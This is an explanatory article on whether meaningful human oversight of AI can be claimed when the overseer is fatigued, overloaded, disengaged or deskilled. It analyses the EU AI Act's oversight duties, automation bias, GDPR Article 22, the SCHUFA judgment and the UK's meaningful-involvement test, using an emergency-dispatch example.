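# Meaningful human oversight of AI, and whether it can be claimed when the overseer is degraded

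## What is human oversight of an AI system, and when is the overseer degraded?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Examples include a senior radiologist auditing the findings of diagnostic software and a safety driver supervising a self-driving test car. Researchers have studied this kind of supervision for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires that people be able to oversee certain risky systems effectively while those systems are in use. It contains no rule for an overseer who is exhausted, drunk, swamped with work or out of practice.

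### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that somebody has to assign the job, so a colleague who happens to spot an error is not an overseer. Oversight consists of monitoring and intervention. Monitoring means continually observing the system's behaviour and outputs and comparing them with a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. Intervention means responding to a risk found through monitoring by correcting an output, halting a process, passing a decision to someone senior, or sending the system back for retraining.

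Intervention depends on monitoring, because the overseer must recognise when to act as well as have the means to do so. A stop button is no use to someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong, and fatigue can keep an overseer from noticing a problem even though the button still works.

How much the overseer has to notice depends on the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm. In a handover, the person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person has to spot inadequate behaviour and decide whether to override it. The most demanding is synergy, where the person and system together do better than either would alone. A tired person can respond to a failure that triggers an alert far more easily than they can notice one that doesn't, and most of the hard cases involve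 failures without an alert.

Oversight can also happen on different timescales. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in head scans, a radiologist may correct one patient's report within minutes, while a safety officer watches over weeks for drift, a gradual decline in the system's performance. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), concentrates on real-time oversight because it is the only kind in which a person can still stop an output before it takes effect. The overseer's condition at a given hour also matters most in real-time oversight, since a safety officer who feels unwell can usually leave the figures until the next day.

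### In the loop and on the loop

Real-time oversight takes two forms, which people often confuse. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. One of their examples is a self-driving car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it. The driver is simultaneously in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing.

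A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves its suggestion, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless a person vetoes it within a few seconds. The two fail differently if that person falls asleep. The first stops, which is safe for a lane change but could be fatal if the action awaiting approval is sending an ambulance. The second carries on as if someone were watching. Neither arrangement copes well with a person who is awake but mentally dulled, because that person can keep approving actions without properly assessing them.

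Baum and Laux define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor consciously and to intervene. They argue that approving every case without genuine judgement does not make someone an overseer. They also treat oversight as inherently an on-the-loop role, though they accept that the same person may hold an in-the-loop role as well. Others use the term more loosely. In a talk summarised by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg lists approval of outputs among the many kinds of human involvement that can reduce risk, and adds that the AI Act's own concept covers only some of them. The distinction makes little difference when the overseer is exhausted, because both roles require judging whether the output is right.

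### The dispatch centre, and who is who in it

Suppose an AI system at an emergency dispatch centre uses what callers describe to rank calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency. Crews go out in that order unless the dispatcher changes it, so she is on the loop. It is past four in the morning, and she is in the tenth hour of her shift.

The AI Act's main design and use requirements apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Some are safety components of regulated products, such as AI in robot-assisted surgery. Others have uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as sorting job applications or scoring creditworthiness. Point 5(d) of that annex covers systems intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch police, firefighters and medical aid or set priorities among them.

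The dispatch centre's system plainly fits point 5(d). The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat an almost identical system, which classifies 112 calls by urgency and routes responders, as high-risk. They also treat a tool as high-risk if it only flags life-threatening calls in a waiting queue and the human call-taker keeps the decision. A tool that only transcribes calls and picks out keywords falls outside the high-risk category, because it does not evaluate the call. The guidelines are a draft, but point 5(d) is clear enough on ranking without them.

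Nor can the centre escape the category by pointing to the dispatcher. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard, summarising the draft, explains that human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose for which the system is intended. Having a person there is part of complying with the rules. Those rules do not bind yet: according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline since updated for the amendments of 2026, they apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. (A patient triage system that counts as a medical device may come under the rules for regulated products instead, which apply from August 2028.)

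Three parties matter in the example. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's definitions, defines the first two. The provider builds an AI system, or has one built, and then supplies it to others or brings it into use under its own name, whether or not it charges. Here the provider is the company that sells the ranking software. The deployer uses the system under its authority, and here it is the public service that runs the centre. A service that built its own ranking system would be both provider and deployer. The third is the overseer, the natural person whom the deployer assigns to oversee the system. None of the original sixty-eight definitions in Article 3 covers this person. Lauber-Rönsberg notes that overseers can be employees who use the system in their own work or outside third parties. The dispatcher is an employee who uses the system in this way.

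"Overseer" is a clearer term than "operator", which has two meanings. In ordinary English, and in much of the research on automation, the operator is the person at the controls, and the EDPS uses the word that way throughout. In Article 3 of the EU AI Act, it means a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes it as an umbrella category that allows common rules for all of these, and RTR's *Actors*, the Austrian regulator's overview, points out that it excludes mere users. A sentence about "the operator's duties" may therefore concern a software company or the person at the controls, depending on who wrote it. A self-employed doctor who deploys a diagnostic tool is an operator under the Act, but because she runs the practice, not because she looks at the screen.

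### Four ways for an overseer to be degraded

A degraded overseer is one whose present condition leaves them less able to detect, judge or correct the system's errors than the oversight task requires. This is not a legal term. Whether someone is degraded depends on both what they can do now and what the task demands, so hours worked or blood alcohol level cannot settle the matter alone. The dispatcher in her tenth hour may be able to respond to an alarm when the ranking software crashes, but unable to spot one misplaced call among thirty. Either a fresher person or an easier task can therefore remedy the problem.

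An overseer is degraded when they perform worse than they normally would, and normal performance is already imperfect. The EDPS recounts a 2023 experiment published in the journal *Radiology*, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Where the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It can occur without fatigue or intoxication, and degradation adds to it. A person who never had the necessary skill is unprepared rather than degraded, because they would lack it even when well rested. The EDPS describes such a case in the Basque Country, where judges and police officers reportedly lacked the training to interpret a risk score for partner violence.

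Four kinds of degradation are worth separating because they differ in cause and duration. This division and the judgements about who usually causes each kind are analytical and have no standing in the Act.

The most familiar kind of degradation is temporary bodily impairment from fatigue, alcohol, illness or medication. Responsibility depends on the cause. An overseer who drinks before a shift is responsible for the impairment, whereas fatigue on a night shift usually starts with the roster, which the deployer writes, even if poor sleep at home makes it worse. Illness is often nobody's fault, but the deployer decides whether there is anyone to take over. The EDPS counts healthy working hours among the conditions organisations should provide for effective oversight, which makes the employer at least partly responsible for fatigue.

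A well-rested overseer can still be overloaded, with more cases or alarms than anyone could judge in the time available. The overseer mostly recovers when the queue shortens. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, excessive workloads were among the things that kept them from doing so meaningfully. The advisers also had too little training and unclear guidelines, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides, so the case does not isolate the effect of overload. It does show that overload typically comes from the deployer's staffing and targets. The system's design adds to it when the software raises more alerts than a person can examine.

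Overseers can also disengage when they have too little to do. When a system is right for hour after hour, their attention drifts. Part of this is the vigilance decrement, psychologists' term for the decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on. The best-known accident happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that her distraction had impaired her ability to act in time, and that Uber's system did too little to detect and counter such distraction. According to the EDPS, it is not certain that monotony led her to use the phone, and picking it up was her own act. Still, disengagement usually results from the design of the system and of the job around it. As Baum and Laux put it, the on-the-loop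 role demands sustained vigilance without the engagement that comes from taking part.

The last kind of degradation, loss of skill, persists after rest. An overseer who used to rank calls herself, but for three years has only checked a machine's ranking, may have lost some of the skill that checking needs. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice that would prepare them. Baum and Laux give an invented example of a subtler problem. A clinician who works for a long time with an early-warning system in intensive care gradually comes to assess danger the way its models do. She still knows a great deal, but her judgement is no longer an independent check on the system, even when she overrides it. Lasting loss of skill usually comes from a design that removes the practice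 and a deployer who schedules nothing to replace it. The overseer can do little about it alone and may not know that it has happened.

These kinds of degradation can occur together. In her tenth hour, the dispatcher is short of sleep and may just have had a rush of calls after a motorway crash. The ranking has been sound since midnight, and she has not done the sorting herself for years. Anyone trying to help her would need to know which of these was impairing her oversight, because a break that relieves fatigue will not restore a skill that needs retraining.

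Now a man calls with an aching jaw and nausea. He does not mention chest pain, and the system puts him ninth on the list. A fresh dispatcher might think of a heart attack and move him up. The one on duty is at her desk, trained and fully authorised to reorder the list, but she may look at the entry and see nothing wrong. Baum and Laux observe that when a system acts unless someone intervenes, watching carefully and choosing to leave an output alone makes no causal difference to that output. The man stays ninth whether she checked the ranking and agreed with it or had stopped taking it in an hour ago, and nobody could tell which from the list afterwards.

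## What does the EU AI Act require?

Article 14 governs the design of the ranking software and binds its provider, not the dispatcher. The provider's engineers may have finished their work years before her shift. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose suitable overseers and support them. Neither article has a rule for a degraded overseer, so whether the Act covers her condition at four in the morning depends on general words such as "effectively", "support" and "context of use". Courts have not interpreted those words because the high-risk rules do not apply yet, so no reading of them is settled law.

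### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The first paragraph of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's text consolidated to 27 July 2026, sets the basic requirement that providers design and develop high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that natural persons can effectively oversee them "during the period in which they are in use". This means people must be able to oversee the system, but it does not guarantee that somebody is doing so at a given moment. However, dispatch software is in use all night, and if only a well-rested person could supervise it, it is hard to see how people could oversee it effectively throughout that period.

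The second paragraph sets the aim of preventing or minimising risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist despite the Act's other requirements. These requirements include accuracy and data quality, so a provider cannot substitute an alert human for sound software. The aim covers both use for the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies, including its context and conditions. It defines such misuse as use outside that purpose which may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. An exhausted dispatcher who ranks calls with the software is still using it for the purpose the provider sold it for. If the provider markets it for round-the-clock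 emergency work, night shifts are arguably among the conditions of use, and the provider could not dismiss the fatigue they cause as misuse.

Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must be commensurate with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures before the sale for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the dispatch centre, a screen that highlights calls on which the software is unsure would be a built-in measure, and a second dispatcher on nights would be one for the deployer. The provider must identify the measures, whichever type is used, so if it doesn't consider night staffing, the centre has no staffing measure to carry out under Article 14.

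The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

- (a) understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret the output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

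Fatigue most directly affects points (a) and (c), because they require clear thinking. Point (e) lets the overseer halt the system but does not require the system to halt by itself when nobody is attending to it.

Under the fourth paragraph, overseers must be "enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to exercise the five abilities. On a narrow reading, a provider need only supply clear documentation and working controls, and is not responsible for how the overseer uses them. On a broader reading, the people who do the job must be able to exercise the abilities under their actual working conditions. The broader reading fits the text better, because the paragraph's stated purpose is to implement the first three, and the first requires effective oversight during use. Proportionality still limits what the provider must do. A provider of recruitment software could reasonably do less about tired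 overseers than a provider of dispatch software, since a recruiter can leave applications until the morning.

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Under Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces beneath the article, the two people may come from the same organisation, one of them may be the person using the system, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

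This is the only case in which Article 14 requires a second person, and so the only one in which it provides a safeguard against a single overseer being impaired. The safeguard is incomplete, because two colleagues at the end of the same shift may both be exhausted. The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is wide, because police and border forces are among the most likely users of such systems. For searches of recorded material, the European Commission's text of *Article 26* still bars law enforcement authorities from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the system's output.

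The word "meaningful" does not appear in the five paragraphs of Article 14. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) quotes an opinion in which the European Parliament called for "meaningful human oversight based on appropriate training" to overcome automation bias and referred to experiments on the subject. The legislators used "effectively" instead and left out the reference to experiments. The difference matters in practice because, according to the paper, an organisation can meet the Act's oversight duties and still be making an automated decision under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

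### Risk management and instructions for use

A provider has to choose oversight measures in light of the risk management process that the European Commission's text of *Article 9* requires throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks, evaluate them, take account of data gathered after the sale, and adopt measures that reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

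The measures come in an order of preference. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for risks that cannot be eliminated, and give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. So a provider that could make doubtful calls stand out on the screen should do so, rather than only warn about the dangers of night work in the manual.

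Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, so it covers only part of the risk from an overseer's fatigue. The provider decides how many alerts the software raises and how long the dispatcher sits with nothing to do, and both affect how much harm her fatigue can cause. But the provider does not write her roster and cannot know that she has a newborn at home.

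When reducing the risks of use, the provider must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training to be expected of the deployer, and the "presumable context" of use. Of these, only "context" is broad enough to include a long shift, because a person still has their knowledge and training at the end of one.

Under Article 9, the provider must set metrics and probabilistic thresholds in advance and test the system against them before sale. The tests must ensure compliance with all the high-risk design requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight, so the provider arguably has to test whether people can oversee the system as well as whether the software is accurate. Article 9 has no rules on who the test subjects should be or at what time of day they should be tested.

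The provider must then pass on what it learns to the deployer. The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires instructions for use that describe the human oversight measures. The instructions must also cover any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the system's logs. An overseer's fatigue could be such a circumstance, particularly if the provider's tests show that people miss more errors late in a shift.

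Article 26 requires the deployer to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to follow the provider's instructions. If the provider found that dispatchers overlook more misplaced calls after six hours, and wrote in the instructions that nobody should oversee the ranking for longer than that, the centre would have a legal duty to organise its shifts accordingly, although the Act itself sets no limit on hours. This is probably the firmest way the Act could regulate an overseer's condition, but it depends almost entirely on what the provider writes. A provider might omit such a limit because it makes the product expensive to staff, or set a very strict one so that the deployer takes the blame when something goes wrong.

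### The deployer's choice of overseer

If the instructions don't cover the overseer's condition, the main remaining provision is Article 26(2). As worded in May 2026, it requires deployers to assign oversight to people "who have the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

An overseer who is exhausted or drunk still has her authority and training, but whether she still has the necessary competence is more open to argument. The Act's use of the present tense suggests that she must be competent while overseeing, not merely when appointed. On that view, a dispatcher who has lost the skill of ranking calls no longer qualifies, even if her training records are in order. It is harder to argue that temporary impairment removes competence. Most people would call a drunk surgeon unfit to operate, but few would say he had temporarily stopped being a competent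 surgeon. The requirement for "support" applies more naturally to fatigue and overload, since support could include breaks, a relief dispatcher or a cap on the queue, though it would do little about an overseer who drinks in secret.

Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the provider's measures, so the centre has considerable latitude over how it provides support. The same paragraph preserves the deployer's other obligations under EU and national law, so employment law on working hours and safety at work still applies. Its rules may well be more specific about fatigue than anything in Article 26.

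Deployers must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, as the Act defines it, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. This duty covers the system and does not require the deployer to monitor the person overseeing it. But a centre that was using the software exactly as instructed might still have to act if it discovered that its night staff were routinely missing dangerous rankings. The logs could help reveal such a pattern, and the deployer must keep those under its control for at least six months.

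Recital 73 supports a generous reading of these duties. Under it, oversight measures should, where appropriate, "guarantee" that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority, and systems should include mechanisms to guide and inform them on whether, when and how to intervene. A prompt that flags a doubtful ranking would be such a mechanism, and a tired person needs it more than a fresh one. But recitals help interpret a law without creating duties themselves. Recital 73 also refers to the "human operator", using "operator" in its everyday sense rather than the sense defined in Article 3.

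The dispatch centre has one more duty because it is a public service. The European Commission's text of *Article 27*, also in the wording of May 2026, requires some deployers to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to bodies governed by public law, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of systems for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. An ordinary private company that sorts job applications does not have to do this assessment, although its software is high-risk.

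The assessment must describe the period and frequency of use, the people likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how the deployer will implement human oversight in line with the instructions, and what will happen if the risks materialise. The deployer must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the information when it considers that something has changed. A centre that runs its software through the night with one dispatcher on duty would have to describe how oversight works during those hours. Article 27 requires this description but sets no standard of its own for how good the oversight must be.

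Article 4, on AI literacy, is broader and weaker. It covers all AI systems and all staff who deal with them, including overseers. The original 2024 text required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of literacy. The amended version, which the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, quotes in *AI literacy*, requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that no one has to guarantee a specific level for any individual. Literacy training might teach a dispatcher that fatigue makes people rely on the machine, but it cannot make her less tired.

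### Awareness of automation bias

Automation bias is the only human weakness that Article 14 names. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier provision of EU law that explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias. The Commission's draft of April 2021 already included automation bias, and they found nothing in the legislative history to explain why it alone was named.

Their main criticism is that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but does not regulate the bias itself. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as only a duty to notify. A provider could put a warning on the login screen and do nothing more. The dispatcher may read that warning at the start of her shift and agree with it, but ten hours later still leave the list as the software ordered it.

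The duty also falls on the provider, which controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Drawing on psychological research, Laux and Ruschemeier list a person's momentary state, such as tiredness, and lasting traits, such as conscientiousness. They also list accountability, training, the interface, workload, task complexity and the social environment. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls workload and the working environment. Article 26, which sets out the deployer's duties, does not mention automation bias.

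To close this gap, they propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. If the legislators thought automation bias important enough to name, the competence, training and support that overseers need should include help with it, at least where the deployer controls the causes. They call this interpretation possible and plausible. It would matter a great deal for degraded overseers, because a deployer required to address the causes of automation bias would have to look at its rosters and queues. It is less certain that the duty extends that far, because the text mentions only awareness of the bias, and shortening a queue reduces the bias without making anyone more aware of it.

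Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that a provider is responsible for whether overseers actually become aware. Article 14 requires effective oversight, and they say that requirement would be meaningless if nobody checked whether the awareness measures worked. This is a strong argument for making providers test their designs on people, but a weaker one for holding a provider responsible for what one dispatcher had in mind on a particular night, because the duty is to enable awareness, and only as far as is proportionate.

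Proving a breach would be difficult in any case. Awareness is an internal state, and a single decision rarely reveals bias. When the dispatcher leaves the man with the aching jaw in ninth place, she may be relying too much on the software or making a mistake she would have made without it. Psychologists usually need many decisions to tell the difference, and re-creating the situation as an experiment would probably cost too much and take too long. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers were told about automation bias and look for signs of inattention in the time stamps of their decisions.

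Sometimes there is no agreed right answer to measure the overseer against. In one of their examples, the provider of recruitment software treats a selection as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 30% and the men's is 40%, so the ratio is 75%, below the provider's threshold. The overseer might still judge the process fair, and is not bound by the provider's threshold, because EU non-discrimination law has relied less on statistics and more on context. Whether an overseer who accepts the selection has trusted the system too much depends on whose standard applies. Overseers are easier to assess in dispatching, because the hospital will usually find out whether the man was having a heart attack.

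Replacing awareness with a direct duty to reduce automation bias would not be simple either. People can also trust software too little, and a provider anxious to avoid automation bias might design warnings that encourage overseers to overrule good advice. In a dispatch centre, that would mean moving the wrong patients up the list. Laux and Ruschemeier would prefer harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. Testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias would be ideal, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies are keen to impose that cost on all high-risk systems, and a checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

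### Draft guidelines and a draft standard

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, and Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias can also cause harm in systems outside that category. Article 6(3) exempts a system used for a purpose listed in Annex III if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition covers software that looks for deviations from earlier decision-making patterns and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". A program that checks a teacher's finished marks for inconsistencies might qualify. The provider decides whether the exemption applies before selling the system, and no authority has to approve that decision. If the program does qualify and the teacher changes marks whenever it flags one, the software is in effect doing the marking, but Article 14 does not apply to it.

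The European Commission's guidance so far concerns which systems count as high-risk. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared on 19 May 2026, in separate parts for general principles, regulated products and the uses in Annex III. The law firm Arthur Cox agrees with Addleshaw Goddard's reading that human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk category. Human review does count in narrow exceptions such as the one for the marking software, but it has to be "proper", and a review by an exhausted person might not qualify.

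The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a summary by the software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation on the guidelines closed on 23 July after an extension, and that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. No final version had appeared by early October. It will not explain what effective oversight is, because it covers only classification. The Commission has also announced guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which had not been published when the May draft appeared. Those would be the natural place to address an overseer's condition.

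More detail may come from technical standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing at the Commission's request. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), these will become harmonised standards once the Official Journal publishes them, and a provider that follows one will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The presumption concerns the design requirements, so it would not settle whether a dispatch centre had chosen and supported its staff properly under Article 26.

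The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft, so following it gives a provider no presumption of conformity. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026, and its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives 7 October 2026 as the end of the public enquiry.

The full text is for sale, but DIN publishes the table of contents. Several headings concern matters that Article 14 leaves open. The part on risk management has clauses called "Reaction timeframe", "Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", "Overload and conflict" and "Review of oversight assignments". Oversight measures fall into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. The part called "Automation bias and human factors" has one clause on awareness and another called "Testing for automation bias". Other clauses cover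 disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs, moving to a safe state and, for remote biometric identification, the independence of reviewers.

The headings do not show what a provider would have to do. "Overload and conflict" might limit workload or only require the provider to consider it. The page numbers show that the treatment is brief, because the clauses on overload and on reviewing assignments fit on a single page, as do the two on automation bias. No heading mentions fatigue, alcohol or fitness for duty, though the text beneath one of them might. The heading on testing is the most interesting given what Laux and Ruschemeier wrote a year earlier, because it suggests that the drafters were at least willing to take up the costly option.

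### When the rules apply

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 to regulated products. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, postponed those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The EU adopted the amendment on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

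The Commission proposed that the obligations begin only after it had confirmed that harmonised standards and other compliance tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Council and the Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates. If prEN 18229-3 is late, providers will therefore have to satisfy Article 14 without it.

For some products, Article 14 will apply in a reduced form or not at all. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act contains a new Article 2(13), which lets the Commission limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where other EU product law gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems this covers. Most of the Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly to AI in products covered by Section B of Annex I, which includes cars,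 trains and aircraft. A safety driver in a self-driving test car, like the one in Tempe, would come under vehicle law instead.

The European Commission's draft guidelines summarise a transitional rule for systems already in use. The Act applies to these systems only if their design changes significantly after a cut-off date, which the draft still gives as 2 August 2026. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A dispatch centre that bought its ranking software before the cut-off might therefore not have to meet the Act's oversight rules until August 2030, provided the software is not significantly redesigned.

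## When does a person's involvement count as meaningful?

The word "meaningful", which is absent from Article 14, comes from data protection law and the debate on autonomous weapons. In data protection, it distinguishes a decision a person really made from one they merely signed. In the weapons debate, it concerns whether a person can be held responsible for a killing. Both debates raise the question of what the person involved must be capable of, though neither began with tired overseers.

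### Token review under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples include the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented to it. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision.

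Regulators do not accept that a decision stops being "solely" automated just because an employee clicks "approve" on it. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), as insisting that "human input needs to be meaningful". *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI, London's local-government innovation office, and the law firm Shoosmiths, likewise asks for a prompt and competent review that is "more than a token gesture".

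LOTI uses "competent" to describe the review, whereas Article 26 of the AI Act refers to the overseer's competence. A surgeon who operates drunk may still have his competence, but nobody would call the operation competent. A test of the review therefore catches temporary impairment more easily than a test of the person, although LOTI's advice is not binding.

Wilson and colleagues use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, to mean mentioning a "human in the loop" to reassure people without explaining what that human does. The GDPR gives organisations a reason to do this, because its special protection for automated decisions no longer applies once a person genuinely takes part. If a nominal reviewer is enough to remove that protection, the person affected may be worse off than with no reviewer.

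### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely consumers are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked SCHUFA about her data, it told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores in general, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

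The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case, saw a gap in the law. If only the lender counted as making a decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it lacked the information. The Court of Justice closed the gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's observation that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the law firm Bristows adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the individual never invokes it.

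The judgment makes it harder to rely on a human's formal freedom to disagree. The lender could have ignored the score, but the ruling turned on how strongly it relied on the score in practice. The Court did not say what makes a review meaningful, and nobody in the case raised the issue of a reviewer too tired to think properly. The Court treated the score itself as the automated decision instead of assessing the lender's review. It took its account of how lenders behave from the referring court, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) explains.

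Whether the judgment applies to the dispatch centre is therefore open to argument. If the night shift almost always leaves the software's order unchanged, a caller whose ambulance comes late could argue that the dispatchers draw strongly on the ranking, which makes it an automated decision that significantly affects him. The centre could reply that its dispatchers check the list and leave it alone because it is usually right, which would also produce a high rate of agreement.

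If the dispatchers' involvement did not count as meaningful, the centre would need a law authorising the automated decision, since it could hardly rely on consent from someone having a heart attack. Symptoms are also health data. Under Article 22(4), an automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards in either case. A centre that relied on its dispatchers to keep it outside Article 22 might come under it if they stopped checking at night.

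Baum and Laux point out that Article 22, on its wording, concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 concerns whether the person was an effective overseer. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who approves everything. But when the dispatcher is on the loop and leaves a call where the software put it, the ranking takes effect without anyone acting. She could be overseeing the system as Article 14 intends while the rankings she leaves untouched are still solely automated under Article 22.

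### The UK's statutory test

Section 80 of the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR. A decision now counts as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Act does not define meaningful involvement, but it names one factor that anyone applying the test must consider, which is how far the decision was reached through profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of such things as a person's health, finances or behaviour. This resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA, which also concerned how much of the decision came from the machine. Ministers can also make regulations, with Parliament's approval, declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not involve a person meaningfully. According to *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars*, an overview by the law firm Kennedys, the ICO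 planned to publish updated guidance in spring 2026.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. A UK organisation can make most significant decisions without meaningful human involvement if it informs people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including health data, so a British dispatch centre would gain less from the change than a lender.

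The wording is still useful for thinking about degraded overseers, because it requires involvement "in the taking of the decision". A dispatcher's training record and her authority to reorder the list show that she could have been involved, but not that she played any part in the decision to leave one man in ninth place.

### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons starts from human responsibility. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) notes that lawyers discussed human oversight of these weapons long before the AI Act. It cites a 2021 report in which the European Parliament insisted that people keep meaningful control of weapons that use AI, so that people would remain responsible and accountable for the loss of life.

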